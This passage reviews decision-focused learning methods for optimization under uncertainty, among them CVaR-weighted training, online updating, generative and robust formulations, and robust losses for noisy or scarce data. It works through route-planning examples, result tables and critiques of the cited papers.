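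The mean of the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$, it averages the worst $1-\alpha$ of all cases. Mandi, Berden and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning*, use the fact that it equals the worst weighted mean with a cap on the weights:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_q \sum_{i=1}^N q_i R_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\ \ 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N},$$

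where $R_i$ is the regret in case $i$. With ten days and $\alpha = 0.8$, the cap is 0.5, five times the usual weight of 0.1. Minimizing CVaR is therefore a form of distributionally robust training. Like a φ-divergence set, it covers changes in how often known situations occur but no new situations.

Their method, RESTRO, applies this to any decision-focused loss by multiplying each case's gradient by

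$$\lambda_i = \sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\eta} - 1\right)\right),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the case, $\eta$ is the loss that marks the start of the worst tail in the current batch, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\beta = 10$, a case 20% above the threshold gets a weight of 0.88 and a case 20% below it gets 0.12. With $\beta = 0.1$, both get about 0.5, which is practically ordinary training. The solver still receives a single prediction for each cost, so decisions take no longer to compute.

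An invented example with two routes shows that ordinary SPO+ can badly need this correction. In it, the features don't reveal which kind of day it will be.

| | 8 days in 10 | 2 days in 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 20 | 90 | 34 |
| Ring road | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Accuracy training predicts the averages, so the van takes the ring road and loses 10 minutes on each of eight days, a mean regret of 8 minutes. The total SPO+ loss over the ten days is lowest, at 140, when the model predicts that the highway is 5 minutes faster. It rises to 200 if the model predicts a tie, and higher still if the model predicts that the ring road is faster. A model trained with SPO+ therefore sends the van on the highway, where it loses 60 minutes on each of two days, a mean regret of 12 minutes.

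With two options and uninformative features, SPO+ picks the one that is better on more days, no matter how much worse it is on the others. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore needed a symmetric distribution for their guarantee. A model trained to minimize the CVaR of the SPO+ loss at $\alpha = 0.8$ instead predicts that the ring road is 12.5 minutes faster, which leads to the better choice.

Mandi and colleagues tested RESTRO on routes across a 5×5 grid, a knapsack with 50 items and a portfolio of 50 assets. They used the usual benchmark data and also created lopsided data, in which some streets cost a tenth of their usual amount 80% of the time and three times that amount otherwise. Likewise, some knapsack items and assets were attractive on average but occasionally very bad. The table gives the mean unnormalized regret over the worst tenth of 1,000 test cases, averaged over five seeds.

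| Problem | Data | MSE | SPO+ | RESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Usual | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Shortest path | Lopsided | 5.36 | 11.04 | 5.07 |
| Knapsack | Usual | 2.30 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Knapsack | Lopsided | 10.73 | 20.54 | 8.07 |
| Portfolio | Lopsided | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.39 |

Training and test data came from the same distribution. But because of the equivalence above, each figure in the table is also the predictor's mean regret under the worst change for it in the mix of test cases, if no case becomes more than ten times as frequent. The table is therefore one of the few comparisons of DFL and two-stage learning under a shift, although the shift is hypothetical. SPO+ would have lower regret than accuracy training on the usual data, but about twice as much on lopsided routes and knapsacks.

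RESTRO removed this weakness, but on routes its advantage over training for accuracy alone was smaller than the variation between seeds. The methods hardly differed on portfolios, probably because the assets had bad periods independently of each other, so the losses partly averaged out. On routes, by contrast, the affected streets all became expensive at the same time.

In a test of scheduling ten jobs based on electricity prices, SPO+ beat accuracy training even after Mandi and colleagues skewed the prices. Tail regret was 242,105 for accuracy training, 238,958 for SPO+ and 227,849 for RESTRO. Long tails alone therefore don't make SPO+ the worse choice, and the danger to it depends on how the rare losses arise.

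Minimizing tail regret can also select a decision that a planner would not want. Mandi and colleagues compare a route that always takes 30 minutes with one that usually takes 40 but takes only 5 on one day in ten, when a tunnel is open. Over its worst tenth of days, the steady route has a regret of 25 minutes, because the tunnel route is that much faster when the tunnel is open. The tunnel route has a regret of only 10 minutes over its own worst tenth, so minimizing tail regret selects it. An ambulance service would surely prefer the steady route, which is faster on nine days out of ten and averages 30 minutes rather than 36.5.

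### Updating the predictor as the data change

All these methods finish training the predictor before the shift happens. A company that learns the true costs after each trip can instead keep adjusting the predictor. If each adjustment takes substantial resources, the company can first check whether one is needed. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) proposes a statistical test for whether a shift has made the current decision enough worse than the best one to justify solving the problem again.

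Capitaine and colleagues' two algorithms adjust the predictor after every decision. They require the company to learn the true cost of every option each time, including those it didn't choose. The features and their relation to the costs can change in any way from round to round, as long as near-ties between the best options are rare.

Regret has a different meaning in their guarantees. Static regret compares the company with the best fixed predictor, and dynamic regret compares it with the best predictor for each round. If the drainage changes halfway through the year, the static benchmark must use one predictor for both halves, while the dynamic benchmark can switch. Both benchmarks use the same kind of model as the company, so neither requires perfect decisions.

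One of the two algorithms, DF-FTPL, refits the predictor to all past rounds after each decision, with some random noise to help it avoid poor solutions. For a model with $m$ parameters and a problem with $n$ constraints, its average static regret after $T$ rounds is at most of the order

$$m^{3/4}\, n^{3/2}\, T^{-1/4} + \xi ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The term $\xi$ is the error of the optimizer that fits the model. The rest shrinks slowly, and it takes 16 times as many rounds to halve it. Since old rounds count as much as new ones, DF-FTPL also adapts slowly to a lasting change. After 1,000 days with the old drainage, it takes another 1,000 days for the new data to carry equal weight.

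The other algorithm, DF-OGD, takes one step after each round, using only the latest case. Its average dynamic regret is at most of the order

$$\sqrt{n}\,\left(\frac{1 + P_T}{T}\right)^{1/4} + \xi ,$$

where $P_T$ adds up how far the near-best parameters move from each round to the next. If they settle down, the bound shrinks. If they keep moving by a similar amount in every round, $P_T$ grows as fast as $T$ and the bound promises no improvement. This can happen even in a stable world, because the near-best parameters for a round depend on that round's single case and may jump about with it.

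In the knapsack experiment, the company picks one of five items in each of 5,000 rounds. The predictor is linear, but the true costs follow a strongly curved function of ten features. Both algorithms had lower average costs than online training for accuracy and an online version of SPO+, although their predictions were less accurate. Their average costs were also lower with 80 items.

The experiment provides little evidence about adapting to a lasting shift. The true parameters change in every round, but each time they are an equal mix of a fixed vector and fresh random noise. They scatter around the same center, so old data stay as useful as new data.

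The comparison with SPO+ is also doubtful. The loss that Capitaine and colleagues give for this baseline differs from the standard SPO+ loss. The gradient of their version always raises the predicted cost of the chosen item, regardless of its true cost. If their code follows the formula, the baseline learned almost nothing from its mistakes.

A further test compared DFL with accuracy training as the true relation varied from linear, which the model could fit, to strongly curved. DFL became competitive only as the relation moved away from what the model could represent. The capacity argument therefore still holds when the model is updated after every round, and with a good model, online accuracy training is likely to be the better choice.

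## Does planning for bad outcomes protect decisions?

Most of the methods so far give the solver one predicted travel time per route, so it can't distinguish a steady route from one that is usually fast but occasionally very slow. Another approach is to predict a range of outcomes, or a margin of error, and have the solver choose a plan that still works well in the bad cases.

Suppose route A always takes 10 minutes. Route B usually takes 5 minutes, but on one day in ten a delay makes it take 40, so it averages 8.5. A planner who minimizes the average time picks B. A planner who minimizes the average over the worst tenth of days (the CVaR) picks A, because on those days A takes 10 minutes and B takes 40.

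| Chance of a delay | Route A | Route B, average | Extra minutes from choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 in 10, as in training | 10 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 in 5 | 10 | 12 | −2 |

A, the cautious choice, adds 1.5 minutes per trip if nothing changes, and it is faster on average only when the chance of a delay exceeds one in seven. If the company expects delays either to double or to stay the same, A is better on average only when the probability of a doubling is above 3/7, or about 43%.

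Guarding against the worst half of days leads to the same choice here as guarding against the worst tenth. Over the worst share $\alpha$ of days, B averages $5 + 3.5/\alpha$ minutes (for $\alpha$ of at least 0.1), which is more than 10 whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.7. Guarding against the worst half is equivalent to allowing any kind of day to become up to twice as frequent, by a result that Mandi and colleagues use.

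### Predicting a distribution

*Gen-DFL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single prediction with a conditional normalizing flow, a generative network that turns random noise into possible cost vectors for the given features. Every step of the network is reversible, so it can also compute the probability density of any cost vector, which allows ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

To make a decision, the model generates a few hundred possible cost vectors, and the solver finds the plan with the lowest average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of them:

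$$z_\theta(x;\alpha) \in \arg\min_{z \in S}\ \text{CVaR}_{c \sim p_\theta(c \mid x)}\left[f(c, z);\, \alpha\right].$$

Here $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average, and values near 0 count only the worst outcomes. Each generated vector covers all the roads, so the solver can also account for roads that tend to jam at the same time.

The training loss is

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{CVaR}_{c \sim q(c \mid x)}\left[f(c, z_\theta) - f(c, z^*);\, \alpha\right]\right] + \ell_{\text{gen}} ,$$

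where $z^*$ is the best cautious plan and $\ell_{\text{gen}}$ is the usual loss of a generative model, which keeps the generated costs realistic. The first term needs many possible costs for the same features, but the records hold only one per day. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second model, $q$, on the data beforehand and use it as a stand-in for the truth.

Minimizing tail regret, which compares each plan with the best one in hindsight, led to choosing a usually slow tunnel route over a steady one. Gen-DFL avoids this problem by comparing with the best cautious plan instead. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it would choose the steady route, because that route's 30 minutes is less than the tunnel route's 40.

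Wang and colleagues train with a surrogate that compares $z^*$ with other plans, to avoid differentiating through the solver. Their printed formula has the wrong sign, since minimizing it would make the other plans look better than the best one. This is presumably a misprint.

### What the theory proves

One theorem bounds the error from using $q$ instead of the true distribution by a constant times the Wasserstein distance between them. The constant in the proof doesn't depend on $\alpha$, which can't be right. If $q$ puts B's delayed time at 30 minutes instead of 40, the two distributions are only 1 minute apart, but the average over the worst tenth of days is off by 10 minutes. $q$ therefore has to be more accurate when the tail is smaller.

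The abstract also promises better worst-case bounds than ordinary DFL. The theorem behind this concerns the regret of ordinary DFL minus the regret of Gen-DFL:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R] \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2L_w}{\alpha}\left(\kappa_1 W(p_\theta, p) + \kappa_2 \lVert b \rVert\right) + \left(\frac{2L_w}{\alpha}\kappa_3 + 2L_c\right)\sqrt{\lVert \text{Var}(c \mid x) \rVert} + \text{CVaR}(\lVert b \rVert)\right].$$

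In this bound, $W(p_\theta, p)$ is the distance between the generated and true distributions, $b$ is the bias of the ordinary predictor, and the other letters apart from $\alpha$ are constants. Wang and colleagues conclude that Gen-DFL's advantage grows when costs vary a lot. But the theorem only puts an upper limit on the advantage, so it would still hold if Gen-DFL were worse. A poorer generative model raises this limit, because it increases $W(p_\theta, p)$.

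The theorem assumes that the objective changes at a limited rate as the costs and the decision change. Its proof also requires the objective to be strongly convex in the decision, so it does not cover the linear route and knapsack problems in the experiments. The proof uses $\alpha$ for both the strength of that convexity and the tail share, so the factor $1/\alpha$ is not evidence that the advantage grows in the tail.

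### Gen-DFL's results

The experiments with artificial data used 320 training cases and very noisy costs. Diff-DRO, one of the baselines, is a decision-focused method with a distributionally robust solver built into the network. The table gives average regret in percent.

| Problem | Accuracy training | SPO+ | Diff-DRO | Gen-DFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio, degree 8 | 16.2 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 3.6 |
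| Knapsack, degree 8 | 21.1 | 22.9 | 21.5 | 19.3 |
| Shortest path, degree 2 | 10.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Shortest path, degree 8 | 45.8 | 81.8 | 39.8 | 13.4 |
| Electricity scheduling | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Hospital beds | 18.5 | 17.9 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

Gen-DFL had the lowest regret in 12 of 14 tests, but its knapsack results did not differ significantly from those of SPO+ or accuracy training. On the hospital-bed task, four of the seven other methods scored slightly better than Gen-DFL, but the differences were well within the uncertainty.

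These figures are averages over all outcomes, so they don't measure protection against bad ones. When the objective is linear in the unknown costs, the plan with the best average depends only on the average costs, as Wang and colleagues point out. That applies to every problem in the table except hospital beds, where the penalty for having too few or too many beds is quadratic, so the rest of the distribution matters too. Gen-DFL had no lead on that problem. Its lead on the others must come from better estimates of the average costs, probably because its network is more flexible than the baselines' predictors.

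The largest gain, on the shortest-path problem, is also uncertain because the list of settings gives Gen-DFL a different learning rate, noise level and dimension from the baselines. This may be a copying error, but if the list is accurate, the methods were not tested under the same conditions. For the electricity and hospital data, Wang and colleagues computed regret with a learned model of the costs. Gen-DFL also trains against such a model, so this measure may favor it.

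In a separate portfolio experiment, models trained with $\alpha = 0.5$ had lower tail regret than models trained with $\alpha = 1$, and the gap widened as the evaluation concentrated on worse outcomes. Raising $\beta$, the weight on the decision-focused part of the loss, from 0 to 10 also lowered tail regret, even with the same kind of network.

This approach requires considerably more computation than ordinary DFL. On a laptop processor, training took about 40 minutes with 200 generated samples per decision, compared with 8 minutes for ordinary DFL. With 800 samples, training could be twenty times slower than ordinary DFL. After training, each decision also requires generating samples and solving a larger problem.

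### A robust problem inside the loss

Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, keep the single prediction but assume that it may be wrong. Caunhye and colleagues guarded against such errors by adding a penalty of $\lambda\lVert z \rVert$ to the predicted cost. Tan and colleagues' method, ILRO, uses a squared penalty instead:

$$z_\gamma(\hat c) = \arg\min_{z \in S}\ \hat c^\top z + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2 .$$

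With ordinary Euclidean length, every plan that is best under one penalty is also best under the other at some setting, and a larger $\gamma$ means more caution. The matching setting depends on the prediction, so the length of error that a fixed $\gamma$ protects against, $\gamma\lVert z_\gamma(\hat c) \rVert$, can differ from day to day.

Completing the square shows that $z_\gamma(\hat c)$ is the point of $S$ closest to $-\hat c/\gamma$. When a point moves, the closest point to it in a convex set moves no farther than it does. Changing the prediction by some distance therefore changes the plan by at most that distance divided by $\gamma$. The ordinary solver has no such limit, because when two plans are tied, an arbitrarily small change in the prediction can switch it from one to the other.

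If the company can divide its vans between A and B, the share on B is

$$\frac12 + \frac{\hat c_A - \hat c_B}{2\gamma},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. With predictions of 10 and 8.5 minutes and $\gamma = 3$, three quarters of the vans take B. They average 8.875 minutes instead of 8.5 under the training conditions, and 11.5 instead of 12 if delays double. A premium of 0.375 minutes thus saves half a minute if that happens.

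However, this penalty spreads the vans without regard to which route is risky. If the predictions were 8.5 for the steady route and 10 for the one with delays, the same formula would send a quarter of the vans onto the slower and riskier route. Gen-DFL's generated samples would include the delays, so at $\alpha = 0.1$ its solver would avoid that route.

The robust plan has a derivative almost everywhere. If the constraints are linear, the derivative is $-P_H$, the negative of Lee and colleagues' filter with $H = \gamma I$. Unlike methods that smooth the problem only during training, ILRO keeps the quadratic term after training, so the gradient is that of the decision rule the company will use. But as with those methods, the derivative is zero when every van takes the same route.

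Tan and colleagues therefore also derive a convex surrogate, RSPO+. In its simplest version it is

$$\max_{z \in S}\left\{(c - \hat c)^\top z - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2\right\} + \hat c^\top z_\gamma(c) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert z_\gamma(c) \rVert^2 - c^\top z^*(c).$$

The surrogate is never smaller than the regret of the robust plan, and its gradient is $z_\gamma(c) - z_\gamma(\hat c - c)$. Training can start with the surrogate and then improve the result by gradient descent on the regret itself.

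### Training can cancel the caution

The robust plan's regret in training depends on its actual cost, and B is faster on average in the training data. A predictor that exaggerates B's advantage, predicting 10 minutes for A and 7 for B, sends every van along B and lowers the average from 8.875 minutes to 8.5, so training pushes the predictor toward this exaggeration. Tan and colleagues prove that with the best possible prediction, the robust plan is also optimal for the ordinary problem. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the robust plan no longer protects against delays, and the vans average the full 12 minutes if delays double.

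The surrogate exaggerates in the same way. If the costs vary symmetrically around their averages, and some technical conditions hold, the surrogate's best prediction is twice the average cost. For averages of 10 and 8.5, the predictions are 20 and 17, which send every van along B when $\gamma$ is at most 3. Tan and colleagues show that such a threshold exists in general and that a linear program can compute it.

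Above the threshold, the surrogate's plan stays somewhat cautious however much data there is. With $\gamma = 6$, a quarter of the vans would stay on A. Tan and colleagues count this as a bias, and on unshifted data it is one, adding 0.375 minutes per trip. But those vans are the only protection against more frequent delays. Abandoning the cautious plan doesn't lower Gen-DFL's loss, because the loss measures regret against that plan.

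Peršak and Anjos (2023), in *Learning Deterministic Surrogates for Robust Convex QCQPs*, account for bad outcomes only in the training loss. Their method is for problems with quadratic objectives and uncertain quadratic constraints. During training, an ordinary solver chooses a plan from the predicted parameters. A second optimization then finds the worst constraints near those observed, and the loss penalizes the plan for violating them. After training, making a decision requires only the ordinary solver, which is faster.

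This works less well for linear problems, as Peršak and Anjos acknowledge, because the robust plan may not be at a corner of the feasible region. No pair of predicted times would make a three-to-one split of the vans score better in an ordinary solver than sending them all one way.

### ILRO's guarantees and results

Tan and colleagues bound how far a predictor trained directly on the robust plan's regret falls short of the best one in its class. For common types of model, such as linear ones, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of training cases. Its main term is also proportional to $1/\gamma$, so they advise more caution when data are scarce. However, the best predictor in a limited class can get worse as $\gamma$ grows, so a smaller gap doesn't ensure a better decision. With training on the surrogate instead, the regret above the lowest possible level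 shrinks like $N^{-1/4}$ if the class contains the ideal predictor and $\gamma$ is below the threshold, and like $N^{-1/2}$ if a further condition also holds.

The RSPO+ experiments used linear predictors for shipping goods through a network and for choosing portfolios. They compared RSPO+ with least squares, SPO+, and a version of SPO+ that switches to the robust solver only after training. This last baseline differs from RSPO+ only in the training loss. Each test had 20 repetitions with 100 test cases, and the comparisons below use medians.

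In the shipping problem with 100 links, RSPO+ had the lowest regret at 80 to 140 training cases and roughly tied for the lowest at 160. Its lead grew with the size of the network and with the curvature of the true costs. With a linear cost function, it did about as well as both versions of SPO+. RSPO+ usually had larger prediction errors than either version, so its advantage did not come from more accurate forecasts.

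Tan and colleagues conclude that RSPO+ helps most when data are limited. That was true in the shipping test, but in the portfolio test with strongly curved returns, RSPO+ performed about as well as both versions of SPO+ at 40 training cases and better than them with more. In the shipping test, its lead was also largest when the costs had little or no noise. If the benefit came mainly from guarding against random costs, it should have grown with the noise. More likely, the robust loss helps when the predictor is too simple for the true costs.

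### New data without a shift

Neither method was evaluated under distribution shift in these tests. Tan and colleagues give distribution shift as one reason for adding robustness, but they drew the training and test cases from the same source, and their guarantees also assume a shared source. Wang and colleagues varied the noise, the number of assets and the amount of data, but report no test in which a model trained under one condition made decisions under another.

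Gen-DFL's claim of robustness covers bad outcomes that are as common as they were in training. With a small $\alpha$ and an accurate generative model, Gen-DFL should also help if those outcomes become more common. The evidence for ILRO covers prediction errors caused by small samples and simple models. It gives little reason to expect protection from a later shift, because training can remove the method's caution.

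It is also unclear how much caution worsens average results. In the version of Gen-DFL that Wang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2026, the chart comparing training values of $\alpha$ covers only the worse outcomes, up to roughly the worst 60%, so it doesn't show how much the cautious models lose on average. Tan and colleagues chose $\gamma$ by the average regret on validation data from the same distribution as the training data. This limits the average loss, but it also selects a small $\gamma$ whenever caution doesn't reduce average regret under the training conditions.

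A company can use its own records to measure how much caution adds to its costs, by planning the same past days with and without caution and comparing the average costs. It can then give the bad days more weight until the two averages are equal. For routes A and B, this happens when delays occur on one day in seven, and the company can judge whether delays are likely to become that common.

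## How do noisy labels and small samples affect decision-focused training?

Noisy or scarce data can lead a company to poor decisions even if nothing changes after training. The same trip takes longer on some days for reasons that no feature captures, clocks log wrong times, and a new company may have only a few weeks of data. In most tests, decision-focused predictors have such a large advantage with ample data that they still make better decisions than accuracy-trained ones when data are scarce, even though their performance drops more. Accuracy-trained predictors can do better when the model is nearly right or when there are few training cases for each feature.

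### When the best decision in hindsight misleads

Schutte, Postek and Yorke-Smith (2023) point out in *Robust Losses for Decision-Focused Learning* that training on regret compares the chosen decision with the one that was best for a single day's recorded costs, which may not be the best decision on average.

Suppose route A always takes 10 minutes, while route B takes 7 or 15 with equal chance. B averages 11 minutes, so A is better by a minute. But with three observations of B, there is an even chance that at least two are 7s. B's recorded average is then at most 9.7 minutes, so choosing B gives the lowest training regret.

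Averaging the recorded times picks the wrong route as often as minimizing regret does. A route's total regret over the three days is its total time minus a constant, so the route with the lowest regret always has the lowest average time. With 10 observations, both methods pick B 17% of the time, and with 100, less than 1% of the time. SPO+ does worse because it picks the route that was faster on more days, and here either route is equally likely to be that one, however much data there is.

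Accuracy training and regret training part only when the model shares information between different conditions. Suppose A still takes 10 minutes, but B slows down in the rain, and the company has one record for each amount of rain (numbers invented):

| Rain (mm) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route B, true average | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
| Route B, recorded | 7 | 11 | 9 | 13 |

Taken separately, the records at 2 and 3 mm each favor the wrong route. A least-squares line through all four records predicts 9.2 minutes at 2 mm and 10.8 at 3 mm, which corrects both mistakes. Regret training only sets the point for switching from B to A. The correct point, between 2 and 3 mm, has a training regret of 2 minutes because the records favor the wrong route on both days. Switching just before 2 mm or just after 3 mm has a training regret of 1 minute, so regret training gets one of the two days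 wrong. Least squares does better here because a straight line is the right model.

Schutte and colleagues also argue that noise draws training toward the most variable options. In their example, all options have the same average cost. If two of them vary a lot, independently and symmetrically, and a third hardly varies, the steady one is best in hindsight only when both others cost more than average. That happens a quarter of the time, while each variable option is best three eighths of the time. Even if the steady option were slightly better on average, it would still rarely be best in hindsight. Minimizing regret itself would not have this bias given unlimited data, so the bias comes from small samples and surrogate losses.

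Small samples can also leave out the conditions in which an option is best. In another of the paper's examples, the owner of a coffee stand turns each day's chocolate into ice cream, cookies or hot chocolate. The records cover only cold days, when hot chocolate sold best, and hot days, when ice cream did. Cookies would probably be best in mild weather, but regret training can give them almost any low forecast without causing a wrong choice on any recorded day.

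### Three robust losses

Schutte and colleagues propose three losses that rely less on the single best decision in hindsight.

The robust optimization (RO) loss compares the chosen decision with a cautious one:

$$\ell_{\text{RO}} = c^\top\left(z^*(\hat c) - z_{\text{RO}}(c)\right), \qquad z_{\text{RO}}(c) \in \arg\min_{z \in S}\ \max_{\zeta}\ \sum_i c_i(1+\zeta_i)z_i ,$$

where $|\zeta_i| \le \rho$ for each cost and $\sum_i |\zeta_i| \le \Gamma$ in total. In the experiments, $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\Gamma$ is one eighth of the number of costs, so a quarter of the costs can be off by 50% at once.

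The top-$k$ loss compares the chosen decision with the $k$ best ones, $z_{(1)}(c), \dots, z_{(k)}(c)$:

$$\ell_{\text{top-}k} = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k c^\top\left(z^*(\hat c) - z_{(j)}(c)\right).$$

At the coffee stand, counting the second-best treat as well would give the forecast for cookies some influence on training.

The nearest-neighbor loss uses the costs $c_{(1)}, \dots, c_{(k)}$ from the $k$ training cases with the most similar features. It mixes each with the case's own costs and averages the regrets:

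$$\ell_{k\text{-NN}} = \frac1k \sum_{j=1}^k \left(c_{(j)}^w\right)^\top \left(z^*(\hat c) - z^*(c_{(j)}^w)\right), \qquad c_{(j)}^w = w\,c_{(j)} + (1-w)\,c .$$

With $w=0$ this is ordinary regret. The experiments use $k=10$ and $w=0.5$. If the neighbors had the same average costs as the case, the averaging would remove about 70% of the noise variance. Real neighbors differ somewhat, so the loss reduces noise but adds a little bias.

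The RO and top-$k$ losses differ from ordinary regret only by an amount that doesn't depend on the prediction, so minimizing either one exactly would give the same predictor as minimizing regret. They change training only when it uses a surrogate such as SPO+ or PFYL, whose gradient contains the best decision in hindsight, $z^*(c)$. The RO loss replaces $z^*(c)$ with the cautious decision, and the top-$k$ loss replaces it with the average of the $k$ best decisions. The nearest-neighbor loss also changes the costs, so it could help methods that don't use $z^*(c)$.

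### Results with few cases and noisy costs

Schutte and colleagues tested the losses on three problems: finding routes across a 10×10 grid, planning round trips through 20 places (the traveling salesperson problem), and scheduling three tasks on ten machines to save energy. For routes and round trips, they generated costs from five features through a degree-6 polynomial and multiplied each cost by a random factor, which lies between 0 and 2 at a noise level of 1. For scheduling, they used real half-hourly electricity prices with added noise, and the predictor forecasts one day's 48 prices from the previous day's.

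All predictors are linear. The table gives normalized regret in percent, with the nearest-neighbor versions marked NN.

| Problem | Training cases | Noise | MSE | SPO+ | SPO+, NN | PFYL | PFYL, NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes | 100 | 0 | 16.0 | 8.9 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| Routes | 100 | 1 | 67.0 | 61.3 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 56.1 |
| Routes | 1,000 | 0 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Routes | 1,000 | 1 | 53.2 | 46.3 | 44.3 | 44.3 | 41.9 |
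| Round trips | 100 | 0 | 22.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Round trips | 100 | 1 | 45.5 | 32.5 | 30.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 |
| Round trips | 1,000 | 0 | 21.2 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Round trips | 1,000 | 1 | 41.4 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 26.8 | 22.2 |
| Scheduling | 100 | 0 | 6.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Scheduling | 100 | 1 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 9.3 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Scheduling | 500 | 0 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
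| Scheduling | 500 | 1 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.9 |

Small samples hurt DFL more than accuracy training. On noise-free routes, training on 100 cases instead of 1,000 raised regret by 5.5 points for SPO+ and 3 points for accuracy training. On round trips, the increases were 5.5 and 1.5 points. SPO+ still had lower regret than accuracy training in every row of the results. PFYL was more fragile than SPO+. It lost its entire lead over accuracy training on routes with few cases and strong noise, and it did slightly worse than accuracy training on scheduling with 500 cases, though the scheduling result comes from a single data split.

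Noise affected the methods more evenly. With 1,000 cases, the strongest noise raised regret on routes by 40 points for accuracy training, 43 for SPO+ and 41 for PFYL. Much of this increase is unavoidable because the test costs are noisy too.

The nearest-neighbor loss was the most useful of the three. With 100 cases and the strongest noise, it reduced PFYL's regret by about 10 points on both routes and round trips. It also helped on both problems when data were scarce but noise-free. With 1,000 noise-free cases, it made SPO+ slightly worse on routes, presumably because there was no noise to average out and using neighbors only blurred real differences.

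With 100 cases, the robust losses were significantly better than ordinary regret in 24 of 36 comparisons across routes and round trips, and never significantly worse. With 1,000 cases, they were significantly better in 13 and worse in 4. Only two scheduling comparisons were significant, and a robust loss was better in both. The top-$k$ loss did best on round trips with PFYL, where it reduced regret from 8.0% to 5.5% with 100 noise-free cases.

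The RO results are puzzling. A route across the grid uses 18 of 180 streets, and the stated budget is large enough to raise all 18 costs by 50% at once. Every route's worst case is then 1.5 times its recorded cost, so the cautious route is the same as the ordinary best route. The same holds for round trips, where the reported regret is almost identical with the RO loss and with ordinary regret. On routes, however, the RO loss changed PFYL's regret by up to 5.6 points, so the code or settings for the route problem must differ from the paper's description.

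The extra computation is small because the new target decisions don't change during training. With $t$ cases and $s$ passes through the data, ordinary training calls the solver $t(s+1)$ times, while the top-$k$ and nearest-neighbor losses need at most $t(k+s)$ calls. For 100 cases, 200 passes and $k = 10$, that is at most 21,000 calls instead of 20,100. The RO loss needs no additional calls, though each cautious problem may take longer to solve.

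Schutte and colleagues did not compare these losses with adding an accuracy term, which improved SPO+ in Tang and Khalil's tests with several tasks.

### More noise with the same amount of data

Lee and colleagues varied the noise on their 5×5 grid and 100-item knapsack at degree 8, keeping 1,000 training cases. A noise level of 0.5 multiplies each cost by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5. The table again gives normalized regret in percent.

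| Training method | Routes, 0.1 | Routes, 0.3 | Routes, 0.5 | Knapsack, 0.1 | Knapsack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 15.6 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 2.33 | 3.24 |
| SPO+ | 4.7 | 6.8 | 10.5 | 0.81 | 1.77 |
| PFYL | 5.4 | 7.2 | 10.4 | 1.09 | 2.00 |
| DBB | 15.8 | 18.0 | 19.1 | 1.23 | 2.07 |
| LAVA | 6.6 | 9.3 | 12.5 | 1.43 | 2.93 |
| PEAR | 4.5 | 5.9 | 10.4 | 0.49 | 1.58 |

As noise rose from 0.1 to 0.5, regret on routes increased by 5.8 points for SPO+ and 5.1 for accuracy training. On the knapsack, the increases were 0.96 and 0.91 points. SPO+ degraded slightly more but still ended with about half the regret of accuracy training. Its regret on routes more than doubled, while that of accuracy training grew by a third, but this difference is mostly due to SPO+ starting with lower regret.

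The random noise factor averages 1, so it doesn't change the average cost for given features, although Lee and colleagues describe the noise as a test of misspecification, meaning a model that cannot represent the true relationship. The linear predictors were already badly misspecified without noise. PEAR's advantage on routes disappeared as noise grew, leaving it practically tied with PFYL and SPO+ at the highest noise level.

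LAVA's regret rose most on the knapsack. It learns only from the decision that was best in hindsight, which noise can easily change. But PFYL also learns only from that decision, and its regret rose no more than that of accuracy training.

### When accuracy training makes better use of the data

All the models in these tests were too simple to represent the true relationship, and DFL has its advantage with such models. If the model can represent the true relationship, noise and small samples should favor training for predictive accuracy.

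Suppose the delivery company must book capacity each morning before it knows how many parcels will arrive. Each parcel of unused capacity costs $1, and so does each parcel that doesn't fit, so booking the median demand costs the least on average. The company's model assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones, and that only the average is unknown. For this distribution, the median is 0.69 times the average.

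Accuracy training, here by maximum likelihood, averages the recorded demand and multiplies the result by 0.69. DFL chooses the booking that would have cost least over the recorded days, which is the median of the recorded demand. If demand really is exponential, the DFL booking has about twice the variance of the maximum-likelihood one. Expected regret grows with the square of the error, so it is also about twice as high for DFL.

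If demand is instead spread evenly between 90 and 110 parcels, accuracy training still multiplies the average by 0.69, so the company books about 69. This costs almost $26 a day more than necessary, no matter how many records the company has. With DFL, it books about 100, which is the right number.

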